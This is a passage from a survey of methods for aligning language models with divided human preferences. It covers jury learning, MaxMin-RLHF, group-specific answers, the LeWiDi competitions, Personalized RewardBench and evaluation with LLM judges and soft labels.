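The proposal also describes how to keep the jury up to date. New participants answer a small set of the original questions, and the developer fits weights for them without retraining the shared functions. Older jurors eventually leave the pool. If opinion moves by at most δ in each period and the pool covers the last ω periods, the error from out-of-date jurors is at most (ω − 1)δ / 2, or 2δ for five periods. Covering fewer periods reduces this error but leaves fewer jurors. Changing the number of periods doesn't help if people start to disagree about a quality that the shared functions don't measure.

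### Protecting the worst-off group

A developer can also set a rule for how to treat groups instead of assigning seats. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train a language model to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst. Their method first sorts raters into a chosen number of groups:

1. Assign each rater to the reward model that best explains that rater's choices.
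2. Retrain each reward model on the choices of the raters assigned to it.
3. Repeat until the groups stop changing.

During reinforcement learning, the algorithm repeatedly finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the language model to raise that group's reward, with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

In a small test, 80% of simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews but did not satisfy the preference for short ones, whereas the new method's reviews were both positive and short. This conflict was fairly easy to resolve because one review can satisfy both groups.

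A second test used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with different tastes. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted the first group's choices with 66.8% accuracy and the second's with 70.4%. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy was 71.6% for the first group and 42.0% for the second, which is worse than random guessing.

Chakraborty and colleagues then used 50 prompts to compare language models trained in each way, with GPT-4 as the judge. On three datasets, the new method's answers beat the original model's 56% to 60% of the time by the minority's standards. Ordinary RLHF won only about 45% of the time when the minority was outnumbered ten to one, but the new method had learned its groups from an even mix of raters. With an even mix, ordinary RLHF won 52% to 54% of the time. This fairer comparison shows a gain of two to eight percentage points,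 which is small for a test with 50 prompts.

The rule can also have odd results. In the grant example, always including the information gives higher-income students a value of 0.4 and lower-income students 1.0. The higher-income students are then the worst-off group, so applying the rule means raising their value. If the language model can vary its answer, the worst-off group does best when the model includes the information only 40% of the time. Both groups then get 0.46, and the average across all students falls from 0.52 to 0.46.

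That calculation requires a common scale for the two groups, which votes don't provide. The developer therefore has to choose a starting point, and that choice can change which group looks worst off. If the developer measures each group's gain or loss relative to a coin toss between the two answers, the same rule would include the grant information 50% of the time instead of 40%.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* describes a more flexible family of rules, which maximise a weighted average of people's utilities while limiting the harm to any person or group. Protecting the worst-off person is a special case. In the grant example, if every group must get at least 0.4, the best policy is to include the information every time. If the minimum is 0.45, the best policy is to include it half the time. The developer must choose both the weights and the limit,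 but can see the trade-offs of each choice.

*MPO* (2025) points out that balancing competing objectives can make MaxMin training unstable, and that training several reward models takes a lot of compute.

### Different answers for different groups

A chatbot doesn't always have to give every group the same answer. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026) proposes a method that uses the information a chatbot has about its users. The developer names the groups in advance, and they may overlap. For each group, the method learns how often to give each answer. If a user belongs to several groups, the method blends those groups' frequencies, and each vote updates the frequencies for all the voter's groups.

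They measured success by distortion, which here is the average utility a group would get under its own best fixed mixture, divided by the average it actually gets. Their method eventually gives every named group the same worst-case guarantee that Nash learning gives the population as a whole. The guarantee improves when a group's members agree. If nearly all of them have the same favourite answer and the limit on drift allows it, distortion approaches 1, the ideal value.

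The main test used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. The researchers turned each training participant's ratings into one simulated vote between two coffees. One of the six groups included everyone, and the other five were based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. In the second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 different personas and rated six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?"

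| Method | Worst-group distortion, coffees | Worst-group distortion, sky answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning, one mixture for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| The new method without separate groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Equal chance of every option, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |
| The new method with separate groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |

A distortion of 1.28 means that the worst-served group got about 78% of the utility it could have had, while 1.08 means about 93%. But choosing a coffee at random gave 1.12, so most of the improvement over Nash learning on that test required no knowledge of anyone's taste. Random choice did so well partly because the test limited how far any mixture could depart from equal chances, so even a group's ideal mixture could serve its favourite coffee only about 73% of the time.

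Random choice did much worse on the sky question, where two of the six answers were factually wrong. The sky test is closer to chatbot use and shows a clearer advantage for the new method, though a language model rated the answers. In the coffee study, the researchers chose the groups by judgment after looking at some of the data, so the gain might be smaller for groups chosen without that information.

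The grant example shows how far the rules can differ. The table assumes the developer knows the true values and there is no limit on drift.

| Rule | Grant information included | Value to higher-income students | Value to lower-income students | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Never | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Highest average value | Always | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Best result for the worst-off group | 40% of the time | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
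| Separate answers | For lower-income students only | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Separate answers are best for both groups here, but the assistant would have to know each student's income.

### Who picks the seats

The person who chooses the jurors can often decide a close case. In the example with age groups, changing two seats was enough to change the verdict, and the search tool would show which two. Critics can use that tool to see how much a verdict depends on the jury, but a developer could also use it to find a jury that will give the verdict they want. Three of the moderators already considered expected verdicts, giving groups more or less say depending on whether those groups would recognise content that others found toxic.

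Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could leave out a relevant group or seat racist jurors, by accident or on purpose. A company could also blame the jury for a policy it had chosen itself. They recommend publishing the jury's make-up and letting outsiders try other juries. People affected by the verdicts could then object to the selection, much as parties in a US court can challenge the improper removal of a juror. Developers could also decide the jury's make-up before seeing any verdicts.

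Defenders of explicit weights reply that pooling also fixes a jury, without stating it. Chakraborty and colleagues show that the pooled vote share is a weighted average:

pooled vote share = sum over groups of (group's share of the ratings × group's vote share)

Suppose one group supplies 74% of the ratings, and 40% of its raters call a comment toxic, compared with 80% of the other raters. The pooled share who call it toxic is 0.74 × 0.4 + 0.26 × 0.8, or about 50%. If the two groups had equal weight, it would be 60%. The 74% may reflect only who signed up for the work, not anyone's view of how much that group should count.

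*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) similarly argues that the disadvantage to minority groups starts with the training objective, so fixes applied after deployment do not address the cause. Freedman adds that when a developer makes the weights explicit, people can audit, debate and change them.

The reply shows that pooling isn't neutral, but it doesn't show that the developer should choose the weights or that chosen weights will be better than accidental ones. A modest use of juries would match the seats to the population that the system serves, which corrects for a skewed pool of raters. Giving a group more than its share of the seats needs a further argument, such as the moderators' argument that people who are often the targets of abuse may be better at recognising it.

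### Whether a type can stand for a person

Jury learning avoids treating a group as if it had one opinion, because two jurors who fit the same description can vote in opposite ways. For example, it fills a seat for a Black woman with a particular rater and shows where that rater's predicted score falls among those of other Black women.

Demographic traits are a poor predictor of how one person will vote, so changing the jury's demographic makeup should matter mostly in close cases. This fits the finding that the changed verdicts were on divisive comments. A developer who wants a particular outlook on the jury, such as that of people who have been harassed online, would do better to select for it directly.

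Chakraborty and colleagues group raters by their choices, so they don't need demographic labels. Their method sorted all the simulated users correctly after four rounds, but the researchers had created two types of user and set the method to look for two. Real raters may not fall into such distinct groups. The public would also find it harder to judge whether a group defined by its choices deserves protection, because its members may share only a pattern of past choices.

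### Votes from people nobody asked

The predicted jurors have not read the comment they are judging. If their votes are used as evidence of what a community thinks, an accurate prediction can be nearly as good as a real vote. But a prediction is a poor substitute if jurors are supposed to hold authority, because predicted jurors can't hear arguments, change their minds or decline to take part. Gordon and colleagues say that their system borrows the idea of a selected group of voters from real juries but leaves out deliberation.

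A developer can check the predictions by asking some real people. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies how to use a limited budget for real votes when a language model predicts the rest. Its method estimates where a real vote would correct the largest error, and can give extra weight to a chosen group or to people whose votes the model predicts badly.

In tests on simulated people, the budget covered 20% of all votes. Doubling the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of the people directed more than a third of the budget to them. The accuracy score for their labels rose by nine to ten percentage points, but the average score and the score for the worst-predicted tenth of the population both fell. Making the method more sensitive to badly predicted people recovered part of that loss.

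These choices made little difference to the language models trained on the data. Ding and colleagues compared four settings on two datasets, and each accuracy measure for people in the training data varied by at most 0.13 points across the settings. Choosing the votes by their method instead of at random improved the scores by at least 0.37 points, so finding the model's errors mattered more than the exact priorities.

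The judgments of small groups are the hardest to predict and the easiest to misrepresent. The toxicity test data included only 54 conservative Hispanic men. If a developer gave all twelve jury seats to that group, the same few people would appear on jury after jury, and sampling 100 juries would make the result look more reliable than it was. The system does not allow seats for groups with too few members. In the moderator study, the researchers had to drop about 4% of the requested seat descriptions for this reason.

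Group-based training has the same problem. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film-review test with minorities of different sizes and found that MaxMin-RLHF approached equal treatment only when the minority supplied about 20% of the data. With less data, the reward model for the minority, the group MaxMin-RLHF was supposed to protect, was unreliable. The paper's own method learns shared features from everyone and only a few weights for each group, much like a reward mixture. It improved win rates by up to 20% over MaxMin-RLHF, but how much it can help depends on how much the groups have in common.

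The method by Brodkey and colleagues also needs more data for small groups. Its main error term shrinks with the square root of the number of voters from a group. If voters are drawn at random, a group that is 2% of the population needs a total sample ten times as large as a group that is 20% for the same guarantee. Recruiting more people directly from the small group would be cheaper.

### When one rule must hold for everyone

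Giving each group its own answer works for coffee preferences, and often for length or tone, but it is a bad way to decide whether a chatbot should explain how to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls. That answer could harm people outside the conversation, so a rule that counts only the user's satisfaction leaves out most of those affected. If users report their own group membership, someone who wants the dangerous answer can claim to belong to the group that gets it.

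Protecting the worst-off group doesn't solve this problem either. If one group of users wants the instructions and everyone else wants a refusal, a rule that balances their satisfaction might lead the model to give the instructions some of the time. This wouldn't be a compromise for the people living near the reactor, because a single disclosure may be enough to cause harm.

A jury can include people who would bear the risk, even if they never use the chatbot. But changing the jury between requests could lead to different verdicts on nearly identical requests. For questions like this, it would make more sense to have real people agree on a general rule in advance, with experts advising them on the facts, and then apply that rule to every user.

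## Checking the result when there is no single correct label

The usual test of a finished model compares its choices with the majority label on pairs kept out of training. This test works when the majority label is the correct answer, but on contested pairs it favours models that copy the majority.

### Three predictions for one pair

Suppose 75% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and three models predict shares of 100%, 75% and 50%. The last column of the table shows each model's KL divergence, which is how far its soft-label loss exceeds the lowest possible loss for this pair.

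| Predicted share for A | Matches the majority label | Matches a random rater | Distance from the vote share | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Yes | 75% of the time | 25 points | Infinite |
| 75% | Yes | 75% of the time | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | Only by a coin toss | 50% of the time | 25 points | 0.13 |

The first two models tie on majority accuracy, although one of them fails to represent a quarter of the population. They also tie on accuracy against every rating, the measure Zhang and colleagues used to test their reward models. It counts each vote separately, but always picking the majority's answer still scores highest. Only the two measures of distance from the vote share give a better score to the model that predicted the share correctly.

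Tests of calibration, which check whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right, can go wrong in the same way. If raters split 75–25 on each of 100 pairs, a model that gives the more popular answer a 75% probability is perfectly calibrated to the individual votes. But a test that uses majority labels counts the model as right on all 100 pairs, so the model looks underconfident by 25 points.

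Other measures need more than one pair. **Detection of contested items** measures whether the model is less certain where people disagree more. **Error per rater** compares a prediction for one person with that person's rating. It should come with a baseline, because a model that always predicts the majority's choice is right for 75% of raters on this pair.

**Error per group** shows which groups of raters a model is wrong for most often. If a model is wrong 10% of the time for nine tenths of raters and 60% of the time for the rest, its overall error is only 15%. Xu and colleagues suggest a related measure, minority regret, which is how much worse off a minority is than it would be under a model built for it alone. These measures don't determine how large a gap is acceptable. According to *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), most fairness evaluations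 in this field report differences between groups without saying what would count as fair.

### Similar accuracy, different behaviour

The choice of measure can decide which training method looks better. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) used 3,113 items, each judged by 100 people on whether one sentence follows from another. Kohli trained some models on majority labels, some on soft labels, and others on smoothed labels, which add the same uncertainty to every item without further annotation. With 20% smoothing and three possible labels, the majority label gets a probability of 87% and the other two get 6.7% each.

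| Training labels | Majority accuracy | Calibration error against the majority | KL divergence from the votes | Correlation between the model's uncertainty and human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 76.9% | 0.036 | 0.226 | 0.49 |
| Smoothed by 20% | 76.4% | 0.077 | 0.175 | 0.48 |
| Soft | 77.8% | 0.098 | 0.136 | 0.64 |

The three have almost the same majority accuracy, and the soft-label models rank last on calibration against the majority. Smoothing achieved more than half of the improvement in KL divergence without any information about which items were contested. A developer who measures only distance from the votes, without the check in the last column, could therefore mistake a model that is less confident about everything for one that detects disagreement.

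With ten raters per training item, models achieved 87–95% of the improvement in KL divergence, but the correlation needed 20 to 50 raters. Most preference datasets have five or fewer per item. Kohli expects the exact numbers to differ for other tasks, so they probably differ for preferences too.

Models with similar scores can also make opposite mistakes. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, collected 6,731 YouTube comments in three Arabic dialects and had three native speakers of each dialect judge whether its comments were sexist. GPT-5.6 Terra and several smaller fine-tuned models had fairly similar scores against the majority labels. But GPT-5.6 Terra flagged too much, including religious advice about modesty and neutral debate about gender roles, while the smaller models missed implicit sexism. A platform that chose between them by score alone would not know whether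 its choice would remove legitimate comments or leave sexist ones up.

Soft labels brought the smaller models closer to the raters on contested comments but further from them on unanimous ones, so an overall average would have hidden both effects. Bazaid and Zubiaga also describe EXIST 2023, a competition to detect sexism in tweets, in which six people labelled each tweet. The team that ranked first when scored against the majority label ranked 14th to 16th when scored against the distribution of votes.

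Models that predict individual raters' judgments are at a particular disadvantage when their predictions are merged before testing. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate speech, a model with one output per rater had the best accuracy of three methods on posts where raters agreed (82.6%) and the worst on posts where they disagreed (54.5%). The study averaged the outputs into a single prediction before measuring accuracy, so these figures can't show whether each output matched its own rater.

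### The Learning with Disagreements competitions

Since 2021, a series of competitions called Learning with Disagreements (LeWiDi) has given researchers common datasets and measures for this problem. Only one of the six datasets in the first round involved a subjective task (humour). The second round, described in *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), moved to subjective tasks such as detecting hate speech and misogyny. It scored systems on both the majority label and the distribution of votes, and its organisers concluded that how best to evaluate systems was still an open question.

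*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on the third round, which dropped the majority label. The fifteen teams that entered could predict the distribution of ratings for each item, each rater's answer, or both. The baseline in the table gives every item the most frequent distribution or label in the training data.

| Dataset | Items | Raters | Distance from the votes, best system (baseline) | Error per rater, best system (baseline) |
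|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, rated 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 872 | 0.746 (1.170) | 15.6% of the scale (23.9%) |
| Irony in nine languages, yes or no | 18,778 | 506 | 0.422 (0.518) | 28.9% wrong (31.6%) |
| Paraphrases, rated −5 to +5 | 500 | 4 | 0.983 (3.231) | 8.0% of the scale (36.2%) |
| Whether a sentence follows from another, one or more of three labels | 500 | 4 | 0.233 (0.595) | 12.4% wrong (34.5%) |

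The two datasets with rating scales use the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of points the predicted votes would have to move along the scale to match the real distribution. If everyone chose 5, predicting 4 therefore gives a smaller distance than predicting 1. The other two datasets use the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute errors in each label's share. The distances can't be compared across datasets.

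Opt-ICL, the overall winner in both tasks, was a large language model trained on more than 40 datasets with a lot of disagreement and then on each competition dataset. When it predicted a rater's answer, its prompt included as many of that rater's earlier answers as would fit. The runner-up, DeMeVa, used ten earlier answers per rater. In Opt-ICL's own tests, including earlier answers improved the results a lot, while including demographic traits made almost no difference. However, another team found that nationality and ethnicity helped a smaller model.

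The top three teams all predicted individual raters' judgments first and then combined those predictions into a distribution. This approach wasn't always necessary, since a team that used no information about raters tied for first place at predicting the distribution on irony.

Predicting individuals was hardest on that dataset, where only Opt-ICL did significantly better than the baseline, by less than three percentage points. The strong results on the last two datasets come from only four raters, who had also written explanations of their labels. The leading systems used those explanations, which can reveal the labels they were written for. Every rater in the test data had also appeared in training, so the competition did not test how well the systems would predict new people.

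When panels are small, the Manhattan distance can favor a model that exaggerates a large majority over one that predicts the true share. Suppose 90% of people would call a reply ironic and five of them vote. All five will say yes 59% of the time, so a model that predicts 100% often matches the panel exactly. Its average error is 10 points, while a model that predicts the true 90% has an average error of about 12. Squared error doesn't have this problem, because its average is always smallest when the model predicts the true share. The irony dataset had about five raters per item, so a team could have improved its score by exaggerating large majorities.

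Small panels also limit how low the error can go. If 75% of all raters would choose a label and a panel has five of them, even a perfect prediction of that share misses the panel's vote by 16 points on average. The best irony system missed by about 21 points.

### A benchmark for individual preferences

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can tell which answer suits a particular user. It uses 2,830 questions, each from a different user, along with that user's earlier questions and a list of points the user wanted an answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered those points and another that avoided them. In one case, the list included communicating with a supervisor. The preferred answer encouraged the user to have a structured conversation, while the rejected one gave narrowly technical advice.

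| Model | Information about the user | Arts and entertainment | Lifestyle | Society and culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | None | 66.6% | 67.0% | 71.9% |
| Variational preference learning (VPL) | None | 58.3% | 67.3% | 67.0% |
| Variational preference learning (VPL) | Profile | 62.7% | 70.5% | 66.7% |
| PAL | Profile | 52.0% | 56.7% | 57.3% |
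| Gemini 3 Flash | Profile and list of points | 97.8% | 99.1% | 98.6% |

The best ordinary score and the last row differ by more than 20 points, which Ma and colleagues attribute to the models' inability to infer and apply what users want. But the models in the main test received no information about the user, so much of the gap comes from missing information. Gemini 3 Flash also had an easy task in the last row because it was using the same lists it had used to write the answers.

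Giving general reward models the user's raw profile made them worse. Results improved when a separate model first turned the profile into a list of likely wishes. None of the personalised methods built on an 8-billion-parameter model matched an ordinary Bradley-Terry model that was built on a smaller model and scored 69% to 71% without a profile. This is a weak test of the personalised methods, however, because they normally learn from several choices by the same person. The benchmark has one question per user, so the researchers had to adapt the methods and train them on other data.

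The pairs also differ in helpfulness, not only in personal fit. Human raters scored the rejected answers 0.4 to 0.7 points lower on a five-point helpfulness scale, which may partly explain how models without any user information got well above 50%. The five raters divided the answers among themselves, so there is no measure of how much they agreed.

Ma and colleagues also argue that the benchmark predicts how useful a reward model will be in practice. They ranked six reward models by benchmark score and by the quality of the answers each one helped to produce. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.26 when the reward models picked the best of 16 answers and 0.37 when they were used to train a language model. For two comparison benchmarks, the correlations were 0.14 or lower. But with only six models, a correlation would have to be nearly 0.9 to be statistically significant at the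 usual 5% level.

### Automatic judges on contested pairs

Developers often have a language model compare answers instead of paying people to do it. Zhang and colleagues gave such a model pairs of answers that human raters had already compared, and counted how often it picked a winner rather than a tie.

| How the human raters voted | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
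| Mostly called it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Contested | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Contested, with strong preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

In MultiPref, the judge named a winner as often on contested pairs as on agreed ones. The groups are small (178 contested pairs and 127 agreed ones), so the true difference could be about ten percentage points in either direction. The judge called more ties where people saw little difference between the answers, which suggests that it can recognise similar answers but not when raters disagree.

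Naming a winner when raters split 3 to 1 is reasonable if the majority's preference is the standard. It causes problems when a developer has deliberately chosen another policy, such as refusing whenever a sizeable group would object. In contested MultiPref pairs where one answer complied and the other refused, the judge preferred the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. On ambiguous requests from another dataset, it scored answers that covered several interpretations 8.5 out of 10 on average, and answers that asked for clarification 6.9.

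Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency in the 50 divisive WildBench prompts they read. The judge preferred the complying answer in every dispute over refusal. They recommend removing such prompts from general benchmarks. That makes the scores fairer to cautious models, but the benchmark then can't show how a model handles contested requests. A developer could keep those prompts as a separate test and compare the judge's verdicts with human vote shares.

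LLM judges also need checking, and a single correct label is a poor standard for that too. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that raters who find two labels reasonable usually have to pick one. Suppose 60% of raters think a comment could fairly be called either toxic or not toxic, 40% think it is clearly not toxic, and everyone in the first group picks "not toxic". The recorded vote is then unanimous, and a judge that answers "toxic" is marked wrong, although most raters would have accepted that answer.

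Guerdan and colleagues propose letting raters mark every label they find reasonable. They compared five commercial language models as judges of toxicity and found that the usual check against single labels could select a judge that performed 34% worse than the one their approach selected.

### The methods compared

No single test suits every method, because the methods produce different outputs and leave out different people.

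| Method | Data needed | Output | Whose views drop out | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Several votes per pair | One winner | Everyone who was outvoted | A 51–49 split looks the same as 99–1 |
| Averaging | Graded ratings | One number | Both sides, if opinion splits in two | The average is a judgment that nobody holds |
| Pooled Bradley-Terry | Votes, with or without rater identities | One score per answer | Minorities, even those with strong preferences | The ranking depends on which other answers raters saw |
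| Dawid-Skene | Votes with rater identities, many per rater | A likely label and each rater's error rates | Raters who consistently dissent | It treats a minority taste as error |
| Distributional reward model | Votes, preferably with strength or quality thresholds | A spread of scores per answer | Nobody by design, but the model can't show who holds which view | Careless ratings look like real disagreement |
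| Annotator-conditioned model | Several ratings from each person, or traits | A prediction for each rater | People with few ratings or unusual tastes | It mistakes noise for taste, or predicts new raters badly |
| Jury learning | Ratings with identities and traits | A verdict from a chosen panel | Groups without seats, and jurors who are outvoted | Whoever picks the seats can decide close cases |
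| MaxMin training | Ratings that reveal groups | One model that protects the worst-off group | Larger groups, when their interests conflict with that group's | Too little data from the group it should protect |

The test should match the method's output and the intended evaluator. If a pair has a checkable answer, accuracy against that answer is the right measure for any of these methods. Tests of a distributional model should measure how far its predictions are from the raters' votes and whether it identifies contested pairs. Tests of an annotator-conditioned model should measure error for each rater and report results separately for people outside the training data. The most direct test of a jury is to compare its output with the judgments of real panels with the same make-up.

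### What a dataset's documentation should state

A buyer can run these tests only if the developer of the dataset has kept and published enough information. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis which found that, after 2022, the makers of major language models almost stopped reporting who their raters were or how they trained them. The documentation should cover six points:

- **Intended evaluator:** whose judgment the labels represent, such as the developer's, an expert's or a population's, and whether raters gave their own preferences or applied someone else's rules.
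- **Recruitment:** where the raters came from, who was eligible, and how the group compares with the population it represents. Bazaid and Zubiaga first recruited by country of residence alone. After some participants' labels diverged markedly from the rest, they also required nationality and country of birth, which may have reduced the disagreement they went on to measure.
- **Raters per item:** the full range as well as the average, and how many items each rater judged, so that readers can see whether a few people dominate.
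- **Individual ratings:** every vote under an anonymous but consistent rater code, including ties, "can't judge" responses and repeated items. HelpSteer2 at first published only average scores and added the individual ratings later.
- **Items removed or oversampled:** how many ratings, items and raters the developer dropped and why, with agreement before and after. Oversampling matters too. A language model had flagged 16.8% of the comments that Bazaid and Zubiaga collected as sexist, but 41.9% of those they sent to raters, so the dataset can't show how common sexist comments are on YouTube.
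- **Aggregation rule:** how votes became labels, including how the developer broke ties, rounded averages and weighted raters.
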